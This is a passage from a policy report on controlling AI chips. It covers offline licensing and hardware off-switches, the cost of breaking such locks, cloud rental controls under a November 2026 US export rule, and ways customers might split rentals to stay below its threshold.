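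The meter could count something other than clock ticks, such as arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to memory. Petrie prefers ticks because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. But ticks don't show whether the chip is forecasting the weather or training a model, so a licence based on them can only permit all uses or none.

Chipmakers already sell something similar. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on a processor. It shows that licence checks can work in a commercial product, though a customer who bypasses the check gains only some extra features.

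### What a thief gets before the licence runs out

If someone steals 10,000 H100s with one month of licence left, the chips can perform only about 10^25 FLOP before the licence expires, assuming 40% utilisation. That is the EU's threshold for a single training run and about 2% of the computation used to train Grok 4. Without licensing, the same chips would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in four years, which is as much as Grok 4's training took.

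A shorter licence reduces the loss in proportion, but owners have to renew more often:

| Licence left at the time of theft | Most that 10,000 H100s can then do | Renewals per chip per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 365 |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 52 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 12 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 |
| 1 year | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 |

The limit takes effect only once the regulator stops renewing a chip's permission. To catch complicit owners who keep applying to renew permission for chips they have sold, regulators could require a recent location check for each renewal. Ansari describes a stricter proposal, in which a chip disables itself if it can't verify its location. Either rule would let a failed location check stop a chip, which location checks can't do on their own.

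A burglar might get even less than a month of use, because a chip in Petrie's 2024 design loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power, and stealing a server means unplugging it. Someone who takes over a running data centre, or finds unused licences stored with the chips, could get the full month. Petrie would let chips store several licences so that honest owners avoid interruptions, but each spare month adds another 10^25 FLOP to the computing a thief could do. To prevent hoarding, the regulator could issue new licences only after receiving signed proof from each chip that it had used its earlier ones.

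Expiry doesn't undo work the chips have already done. If the thief finishes training a model on the last day of the licence, they can copy it and run it on other hardware. A thief who already has a model could also use the chips to run it for up to a month. By the memory calculation for DeepSeek V3, 10,000 H100s could run 625 copies of a model that size.

### A firmware update for existing chips

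Petrie's 2024 design is the quickest to introduce because it requires no new hardware on chips that already have three security features. The chip must reject firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, block a return to older firmware, and have permanent memory its owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and that deployment might be possible within a year.

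Nobody appears to have built it since. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed off-switches among those that still need research and development, a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes.

It is unclear how much protected memory the H100 has to spare. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence uses up one bit, five years of monthly licences would need 60 bits, and daily licences would need more than 1,800. A chip with little spare memory would need longer licences, so it could run for longer in the wrong hands. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply. It would then not need to store a record of old licences, but its owner couldn't restart it without contacting the regulator.

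The design also depends heavily on the manufacturer. If Nvidia signed a version of the firmware with a flaw in its licence check, anyone whose chips still accepted that version could exploit the flaw indefinitely. An employee could also leak the signing key or add a backdoor. The H100's protections were made for cloud customers who share a machine over the internet. Ansari quotes a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that these protections don't protect the GPU's operation from someone with physical access.

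### Thousands of locks on each chip

Petrie's 2025 design, the embedded off-switch, addresses this weakness by putting thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. It generates its own random number, accepts only a licence issued for that number, and blocks its function when its usage allowance runs out. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the functions they control.

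Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate is too low because defences against someone with laboratory equipment take up extra space, as makers of bank cards and payment terminals have found. Even if the circuits were ten times the size, they would use only 5% of the transistors.

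The circuits contain only the regulator's public key, so an attacker who reads a circuit finds no secret to copy. Petrie also suggests putting several circuit designs on the same chip, including some that don't rely on cryptography, so that a single mathematical discovery can't defeat them all.

In one of Petrie's calculations, each chip has 1,000 circuits and each circuit receives two licences a day. A million chips would then need two billion licences a day. That is far too many for people to examine, so officials would have to decide which owners qualify and leave the signing to computers.

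This off-switch is still only a proposal, and it can't be added to a finished chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

### A supervising processor in a sealed case

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could enforce detailed rules on how a chip is used, as well as switch it on and off. The design places a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data going in and out, and seals both in a case that detects tampering. The second processor might allow everyday work without a licence, for example, but require one for a training run above a certain size. Regulators could change the rules through firmware updates, and the processor could block the chip if its owner hadn't installed an update for, say,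 three months.

If someone breaks into the case, the system erases its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently. This would make a stolen chip much harder to exploit in a laboratory, but such a case is hard to build. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the case has to let air or liquid through without letting tools in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) identifies four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these models, although attackers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne conclude that governments can probably defeat the best existing cases, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

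Manufacturers could put the supervising processor on the AI chip itself, which is the most secure option but the slowest to deploy. They could add it to existing servers sooner, for instance by replacing the network card that connects a chip to other machines. A firmware-only version would be faster still to deploy, but no more secure than the chip's existing protections.

No complete flexHEG exists, though some of its parts do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes using such devices to enforce a treaty, calls them conceptual and recommends working on simpler offline licensing in parallel.

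### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A full shutdown stops everything on a chip, including harmless work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes slowing the chip instead by restricting its memory system. It selects four controls, which limit how much data the chip can keep nearby or how quickly it can fetch data. Cutting one of these resources to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

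These results come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100 running language models, and nobody has built the controls into a chip. Each control affects only part of the work. Shrinking the chip's shared cache slows how fast it processes a user's prompt but hardly affects how fast it writes the answer, while adding a delay to the same cache does the reverse. A regulator would need at least two controls to slow both. The main tests covered inference, so the effect on training is less certain.

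Ma and Forzani were mainly worried about an AI system acting against its user's wishes, and they assume that nobody can alter the hardware, though a smuggler with a laboratory might be able to. They also do not specify what would trigger the slowdown. For diverted chips, the obvious trigger is an expired licence, because the holder could block an order to slow down as easily as an order to stop.

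Cutting a chip's speed by 80% when its licence expires may be enough to slow down an attack while someone investigates, but it is a weak response to permanent theft because the thief can keep using the chip. Suppose the 10,000 stolen H100s lose 80% of their speed when their licences expire and run for another 47 months. They then work like 2,000 normal chips and perform about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than nine times what they did in the licensed month. The RAND version of offline licensing, which Ansari describes, leaves an expired chip with 1% of its performance. At that speed, the stolen chips would add about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what they did in the licensed month.

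### The price of breaking the lock

An attacker has to pay once to find a flaw and then usually has to do some work on every chip. The total cost of unlocking N chips is roughly:

Cost = F + cN

F is the one-time cost of finding a way in, and c is the cost of applying it to one chip. For N chips, the cost per chip is F/N + c. The table uses an F of $10 million and two values of c. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a tested estimate for an AI chip.

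| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip if c = $1,000 | Cost per chip if c = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $101,000 | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $11,000 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $21,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,100 | $20,100 |

Assume that unlocking stolen chips has a fixed cost of $10 million, plus a cost c of $1,000 per chip. If an unlocked chip is worth $25,000, about the average price of an H100 or H200, a thief needs about 420 chips to break even. A gang that had stolen 100 chips would lose money by unlocking them. A government with 100,000 chips would pay $110 million to unlock hardware worth $2.5 billion.

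Making the flaw harder to find does little to stop the government. If F rises to $1 billion, unlocking 100,000 chips still costs only $11,000 each. If c rises to $20,000 instead, the total is about $2 billion, nearly as much as the chips are worth, and the smallest theft worth unlocking grows from 420 chips to 2,000. Designers therefore try to raise c, which an attacker can't spread over more chips.

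Petrie's proposal tries to do this with thousands of circuits. If an attacker had to disable 5,000 circuits and each took ten minutes, one chip would occupy a machine for about 35 days. Even with a 99.9% chance of disabling each circuit without destroying the chip, fewer than 1% of chips would survive all 5,000 attempts. The real figures could be very different, but the attacker would have to start again with every chip.

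The size of a sealed case also matters, because the cost of opening it is spread across the chips inside. If opening a case costs $100,000, a single chip is well protected, but in a case around a whole rack of 72 chips the cost falls to about $1,400 a chip. Petrie and Aarne expect larger cases to be quicker to design and deploy, so the protection available soonest would also be cheaper to break per chip.

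### Class breaks and government attackers

All these efforts to raise c fail if an attacker finds a class break that they can copy to other chips as software. Then c is close to zero, and whoever finds the flaw can sell or publish it, so the next thief doesn't have to pay F. A stolen licensing key has the same effect, because the thief can sign valid licences for every chip that accepts the key.

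Similar protections have failed repeatedly. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside its processors, was supposed to keep data safe even from the computer's owner, but researchers found a series of flaws in it. Ansari considers this history a warning that such protection is hard to get right. Manufacturers can often fix a flaw with an update, but someone holding stolen chips has good reason not to install it.

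Varying the circuits within each chip makes a single flaw less useful, and so does using different licensing keys for different batches. If the regulator divides a million chips into 100 equal batches, one stolen key unlocks 10,000 of them. But in Petrie's 2025 design the public key is part of the circuit, so the regulator can't replace it after a theft. In the firmware design, an update could move honest owners' chips to a new key, but the thief's chips would still accept the old one.

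Ansari expects companies that cheat to look mostly for software bugs, and well-funded criminal groups to attempt some physical attacks. Governments can do much more to a single chip, but Ansari thinks altering thousands one by one would be uneconomic even for them. The greater danger is that a government adds a backdoor to the design or at the factory, which would put it in every chip in a production run. Petrie would look for such backdoors by taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the approved design.

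Ansari's standard for governments is that tampering should leave evidence. This suits an agreement with inspections, where a country has something to lose if inspectors find a damaged seal. It is much less useful against a government that openly uses smuggled chips and will never let inspectors see them. Against such a government, the chip has to disable itself before the tampering succeeds. Petrie and Aarne similarly argue that evidence of tampering is enough to verify past behaviour, but that controlling future use requires a case that can destroy the chip's ability to work.

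### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia opposes kill switches on principle. Reber points out in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs are in medical scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia argues that a hardware control would be a permanent security flaw, damage customers' trust and harm American economic and national security. The company prefers software features that users control.

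Some of these objections don't apply to offline licensing. Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, objects to controls that can disable a chip remotely without its user's knowledge or consent. A licensed chip needs no remote connection, and its owner knows when the licence expires. A regulator could also limit the requirement to data-centre chips and exempt the GPUs in scanners and radar systems. User-controlled software is no substitute for licensing, because the smuggler would control the software on a diverted chip.

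But Nvidia is right that licensing creates a single point of failure. A regulator that can stop 10,000 smuggled chips by not renewing their licences can also stop a legitimate data centre, and hospitals may depend on that data centre even if their scanners are exempt.

A technical fault could stop chips by accident. If the licensing service fails for two days, all chips with one-day licences will stop, as will about 7% of chips with 30-day licences that owners renew at the last minute. If owners renew the 30-day licences a week early, none of those chips will stop, but a thief may get up to an extra week of use. Petrie suggests licences that last at least several days, with backup channels such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site.

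If an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. The regulator can keep backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. A sealed case that disables its chip when it detects a break-in could also do so by mistake. If this happened to 0.1% of cases a year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $2.5 million.

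*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests limiting the damage from any shutdown with a basic set of permitted uses that no regulator can withdraw, which it compares to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence might still work in small clusters or run approved models. This would keep many ordinary services going, but a thief could use the chip in the same ways. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards may need only a single GPU, so the small-cluster exemption would allow it. Any loophole in the basic rules would also be hard to close, since regulators couldn't force chip holders to update the rules.

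Foreign buyers also have to consider deliberate shutdown. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that they did. Under offline licensing, the power to disable chips by refusing renewal would be public rather than hidden. A country that ran its banks and ministries on licensed chips would have to trust the US government to keep renewing their licenses during a trade dispute or a war. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disabling, and thinks better engineering can't remove it.

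Buyers who can't get chips at all may see it differently. Petrie thinks licensing could let manufacturers sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. This is the best commercial argument for the feature, but such sales would also make mistakes more harmful. If the United States sold China a million licensed chips and someone then broke the lock, it would have lost control of more chips than smugglers had delivered there by the end of 2025.

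### Millions of chips without the feature

Offline licensing would not stop chips that are already in the wrong hands. An H100 in Shenzhen might be able to accept Petrie's firmware, but its owner would have to choose to install it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and those chips would keep running.

The update could still protect chips that honest owners hold now but thieves might later steal. Petrie proposes requiring it where the law allows, and otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future purchases. Chips could then send signed proof that they had the new firmware and would no longer accept the old version. A data centre that planned to resell its chips could decline the update and give up the warranty, so a refusal would be a reason to inspect the data centre.

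Protection that requires new silicon would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data, for the older generation to lose its value for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, unlicensed chips would remain important to frontier training until sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

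Old chips would stay useful for running models after that. This is a problem for proposals that rely on chips to make open-weight models safer. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting such models may push users towards channels that nobody supervises, and that governments should put safeguards in the hardware instead. Poorer countries could then keep using models they can't afford to train. But a user who wants to avoid the safeguards can run the same model on an older chip. Gomes acknowledges that any such policy has to deal with the transition from older hardware.

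Regulators could monitor some older chips with separate equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests this for chips without built-in security, and suggests switching off any whose use inspectors can't verify. This could work in a data centre that admits inspectors. It would also make unlicensed chips more attractive to buyers who don't admit inspectors, so their black-market price might rise as licensed chips replaced them in legal sales.

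### Who signs the licences

A captured regulator could use offline licensing against anyone, not only thieves. Ansari warns that large AI companies could influence the licensing authority to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it. A captured regulator could also keep renewing licences for a favoured company that had diverted its chips. No improvement to the chip would prevent this, because the licences would be genuine.

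Petrie thinks chip manufacturers shouldn't make the decisions, since refusing a customer could lose them business or bring bad publicity. Both Petrie and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggest requiring signatures from several independent regulators or governments. Requiring more signatures makes it less likely that someone could renew a chip's permission with stolen keys, but more likely that an honest owner can't get a renewal. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that each regulator loses its key to a thief and, separately, a 5% chance that it is unable or unwilling to sign when an honest owner needs a renewal.

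| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that an honest renewal fails |
|---|---|---|
| The only regulator's | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring approval from two of three regulators reduces both risks. The calculation assumes the regulators fail independently, which isn't guaranteed. If all three stored their keys on the same model of security device, one flaw might expose every key. Three allied governments might also give in to the same political pressure.

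The choice also affects who can shut down an honest owner's data centre. If all three must sign, any one of them can do so by refusing, while under a two-of-three rule, two must refuse. A buyer worried about American pressure would prefer a rule that lets any one of several governments renew its licences, but a smuggler would then need only one friendly government.

Routine renewals would hardly be slower, since computers can collect three signatures within seconds. The delay comes when the regulators disagree about whether the chips are stolen. Under a two-of-three rule, renewals continue until two regulators accept the evidence. If the 10,000 stolen H100s are due for renewal on different days of the month, the thief gains another 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP on average for each week the regulators argue.

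Letting any single regulator briefly suspend renewals while the others decide could save that week. The stolen chips due for renewal that week, about a quarter of the total, would then stop on time. But one government could also use this power to shut down some of a rival's chips for a few days. Nobody has tried to settle these details in a working system. Ansari rates shared control over training runs as speculative because it has no prototype and its designers haven't decided who would sign or what should happen when a signer doesn't answer.

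## Renting computing power instead of selling chips

A cloud provider can cut off a customer without special hardware, because the chips never leave its building. Renting out computing power this way is called hosted compute.

Suppose a forbidden company rents 1,000 H100s through a front company, and the provider finds out after three months. By then the forbidden company has had 3,000 chip-months of computing. If it had smuggled the chips and run them for four years, it would have had 48,000. The provider still has the chips, so nobody has to find or seize them, and it can rent them to someone else the next day. The customer also never gets a chip to take apart, so it can't look for a flaw that unlocks every chip of the same design.

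All this depends on the provider finding out who the customer is and being willing to lose the business.

### What a provider can see

To bill a customer, a provider has to record how many chips the customer used, what type they were and for how long. From these records, it can work out the most computation the customer could have done without reading any of the customer's data. A customer with 10,000 H100s for 30 days can't have exceeded 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even with every chip running at full speed.

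The provider can also measure electricity use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work in step for weeks, constantly exchanging data with one another but sending little outside the building. The load on a chatbot service rises and falls over the day with demand, and requests and answers keep moving in and out of the building. The provider could therefore often tell which one a customer was running. It would be much harder to tell what the model was for, since training a model to design drugs may produce the same traffic as training one to write malware.

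Customers can disguise a training run, for example by adding fake traffic, and reinforcement learning already looks partly like inference. Customers who rent whole machines and install their own software also reveal less than those who use the provider's software. But customers can't hide how many chips they are paying for, so a rule can rely more on that number than on patterns of use.

None of this identifies the customer. For that, providers need know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns it.

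### Whose data centre it is

A large American cloud company has good reasons to cooperate with its government. Its headquarters and executives are subject to American courts, it needs a steady supply of new chips, and it can usually lose one customer without serious harm. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that all the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres) except Meta rent out part of their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power this way.

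The owner of a new data centre in Malaysia, by contrast, may depend on a single Chinese customer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned computing power in contracts of five to seven years. Closing such a customer's account could bankrupt an owner who borrowed money to build for it. An owner who colludes with the customer can ignore warnings, keep the account open and send the regulator false customer records. The regulator is then little better off than if the chips had been sold, though they are at least in a country where the police might help.

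The conditions for selling chips directly to China depend even more on the buyer's goodwill. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a Chinese company that receives the chips must run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep forbidden parties from using them remotely. American officials can't verify these checks on site without Beijing's consent.

### Front companies, middlemen and downloads

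An honest provider can be deceived too. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* relays a Financial Times report that Chinese AI groups were accessing American chips through intermediaries. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

The simplest deception is to hide who owns the customer. A company register in Singapore might list a local director and a foreign holding company, which in turn belongs to a company in Shenzhen. A lender, or a client that buys everything the company produces, can also have as much influence as an owner without holding any shares.

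A customer may be who it claims to be and still act as an intermediary for someone else. A genuine AI company in Jakarta could rent 5,000 chips, train a model on them for a Chinese client and send the client the model. To discover this, the provider would have to question its customer's customers, who have no contract with the provider and no duty to answer.

Closing a customer's account, like letting a licence expire, doesn't undo finished work, because the customer may already have downloaded the trained model's weights. At 10 gigabits per second, downloading the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about nine minutes. If the provider limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the download would take six days, which might give the provider time to notice it. But customers have ordinary reasons to download their own models and would resent the delay.

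Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model in case of a breakdown, so a customer whose provider cuts it off on day 80 of a 90-day training run can take the latest copy and do the last ten days elsewhere. Cutting off access is more effective when the customer is using the chips to run a finished model, because the service stops at once and the customer needs other chips to resume it.

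### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. The main published estimate, from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), is between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents.

The upper figure is the most computing power that Chinese companies could conceivably be renting. King starts from Epoch AI's estimate that companies sold AI chips worth about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the computing power that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers lowers the total to about 9 million. Chinese companies could be renting all of this only if nobody else were renting any, so the figure is a poor guide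 to what they actually use.

The lower figure, 670,000, adds up rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Press reports will have missed some contracts, so it is more of a minimum than a best guess. King also cites a simulation by ChinaTalk analysts that gave about 1 million H100e, enough to increase the computing power available to China by at least 80%.

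King's lower figure is almost the same as Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If both are roughly right, China gained about as much computing power from renting chips as from smuggling them. Renting also gave access to better hardware. King notes that Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that licences for the older H200 reportedly cap each customer at 75,000, while no such limit applied to rentals.

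Another way to estimate rentals is to work out how much computation Chinese companies need and subtract the chips they have at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes the first step, estimating that training and running the country's models requires about 2.8 million H100e in total. A colleague who separately counted the supply of chips got nearly the same number. The author says the estimate involves a lot of guesswork and that both numbers could be wrong in ways that cancel out. An error of 20% in the total would be 560,000 H100e, nearly as much as King's lower figure for rentals, so this method can't yet settle how much China rents.

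Some individual contracts are large. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Such rentals were legal when Carnegie described the deal in May 2026.

### The rule of November 2026

American export rules had long been unclear about rentals. Since 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for" a company headquartered in China. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that this includes Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the rule didn't expressly cover chips that stayed with another owner while a Chinese company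 used them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to meet Chinese companies' demand for rented chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rest of this section calls companies covered by the rule "restricted".

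According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that it does or will. BIS decides applications case by case. Tencent's Japanese contract, at about 540 million TPP, is about 45 times the threshold.

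An owner can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to "linked data centers", separate sites connected physically or digitally so they can operate as a single pool of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that owners with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest.

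Suppliers also have to ask data centres about their KYC checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If a data centre can't or won't answer, Holland & Knight warn that the supplier will be presumed to know of a forbidden use. Jones Day describe this as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. Either way, a data centre that keeps no customer records will find it harder to buy chips.

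The checks also cover the customer's business. A licence may be needed if a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. This rule would cover the intermediary in Jakarta, but it could be enforced only if someone discovered the arrangement.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify which legal prohibition these licences would lift or define the "significant" computing power that requires a licence, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million TPP threshold.

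Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network, are exempt under three conditions. The data centre must provide the computing power exclusively for that purpose, someone must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate new content. The exemption spares ByteDance's and Alibaba's ordinary businesses much disruption. Compliance is hard to check from outside, because a company could use the same chips to recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. A provider that monitors power and network traffic might notice the change.

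The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of their intended use. BIS sees a high risk of diversion in these countries. When it reviews applications, BIS considers how well the country's export controls work and how much the country cooperates with American investigators. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences, but their suppliers must report every transaction monthly. The reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product and the quantity, according to the National Law Review (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore doesn't need the country licence, but it is still subject to the 12 million TPP limit, which has no exception for American operators.

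Chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, which isn't among the five countries in BIS's summary, also need a licence unless everyone in the transaction is on a list of government-approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. An American headquarters is therefore enough for an exemption in Malaysia but not in the Emirates. A list of names is easier to check than a chain of ownership, but it gives no protection if an approved company turns out to be a front.

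### Just below the threshold at ten providers

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for a training run and 0.5% of the computation used to train Grok 4, but nearly five times that used to train Covenant-72B. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export small orders without a licence and set the limit for a small order more than twice as high.

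The threshold also doesn't account for memory, so a customer can rent 758 H200s instead and run 94 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek V3 rather than 47.

A customer who wants more can rent just below the threshold from several providers whose data centres aren't linked. The table shows what this would give a customer using H100s.

| Unlinked providers | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Copies of a DeepSeek V3-sized model |
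|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 47 |
| 10 | 7,580 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 470 |
| 43 | 32,600 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2,021 |
| 215 | 163,000 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10,105 |

Ten providers together supply more than twice the EU's threshold. If a customer trains one model across all ten and loses a third of the computation, which is Epoch AI's figure for eight sites, it still has the equivalent of about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Running existing models across the ten providers involves no such loss, because the copies don't need to communicate.

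A joint training run might make the ten data centres linked, since the customer's software would connect them and divide the work among them. But the rule depends on what suppliers and owners know, and each provider would see only a legal rental of 758 chips that sometimes sent data elsewhere.

Splitting a rental across providers becomes less practical as the amount grows. Matching Grok 4 would take 215 providers, each with its own contract and KYC checks. The limit also seems to apply to the combined access of all restricted companies at a data centre, since WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that "companies within the IFR's scope" receive there. If so, two Chinese customers couldn't each rent 758 H100s from the same provider without a licence, and renting King's 670,000 H100e below the threshold would take about 880 unlinked data centres. The rule could therefore greatly reduce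 the total that Chinese companies rent, even if one company could still rent enough for a medium-sized training run.

A regulator could make splitting harder by requiring every provider to report the ultimate parent of any customer with more than, say, 100 H100s. Adding up the reports would reveal a company with ten contracts, unless it had used ten front companies that all passed the providers' checks. The monthly reports under the new rule wouldn't show this because they cover chip shipments. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That will help officials check how much computing power exists in the country, but not who is renting it.

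### Objections to controlling rentals

Affected companies complain first about cost. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to know far more about their customers' customers than existing contracts entitle them to ask. Some may also have to interrupt services while they wait for a licence. But the checks need not be a heavy burden for a large account. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them bring in about $13 million a year, so a $100,000 investigation would take less than 1% of the first year's revenue. Small customers are more of a problem because several restricted ones can exceed the threshold together, so a provider has to know who owns them as well.

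Counting the chips a customer uses raises less of a privacy concern than asking what the customer does with them. Providers already track chip use for billing, and they can check who owns a customer without opening its files. But they also have to consider whether customers train models for restricted companies, and whether a supposed recommender system is really something else. A customer may regard its client list and development plans as trade secrets, especially if its cloud provider also sells AI models. An independent auditor could examine this information and tell the provider only whether the customer complies.

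Data centres also stand to lose business. Before the rule came out, Nvidia told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times what the rule now allows without a licence. The loss looks manageable for the cloud industry as a whole, because King's lower figure for Chinese rentals is about 7% of the computing power available for commercial rent, and other customers may take up the capacity. Owners of Southeast Asian data centres built for Chinese customers will have more trouble absorbing the loss.

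A ban on renting could also increase smuggling. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that companies had little reason to divert chips to China while they could apparently serve Chinese customers legally from a neighbouring country. If those customers now buy smuggled chips, the United States loses the ability to cut them off. BIS could reduce this risk by licensing some rentals from providers it trusts, if they agree to report what they see and close accounts on request. The case-by-case review allows for this, but BIS would have to accept that Chinese companies will finish some training runs before it ends their access.

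BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. BIS now argues that, apart from the service itself, a change in how a data centre uses its chips counts as a transfer of the chips. The rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it apparently doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia.

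BIS also claims that a rental has been illegal since 2023 if a restricted company bought the chips through someone else or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. The claims could also discourage cooperation, because an owner that thought its contracts were legal may now be reluctant to show BIS its customer records.

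Enforcement abroad depends mostly on controlling the supply of new chips. BIS can't send officers into a Malaysian data centre to close an account, but it can stop the owner from buying more American hardware. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The threat of losing access to new chips should work well on a company that plans to expand, but an owner who already has enough chips can ignore it for years, until the hardware wears out or falls too far behind newer models.

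## Treaty limits and hidden stocks of chips

Export rules and rental limits are meant to keep some actors behind others. A treaty could instead cap the size of training runs for everyone, including the governments that sign it. Without a cap, someone with a fixed stock of smuggled chips falls further behind each year as frontier developers buy more. But a cap would stop compliant developers from training ever larger models, so a secret stock would keep its relative value, and a large enough one could put its owner in the lead.

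### Proposed caps and what happens after a breach

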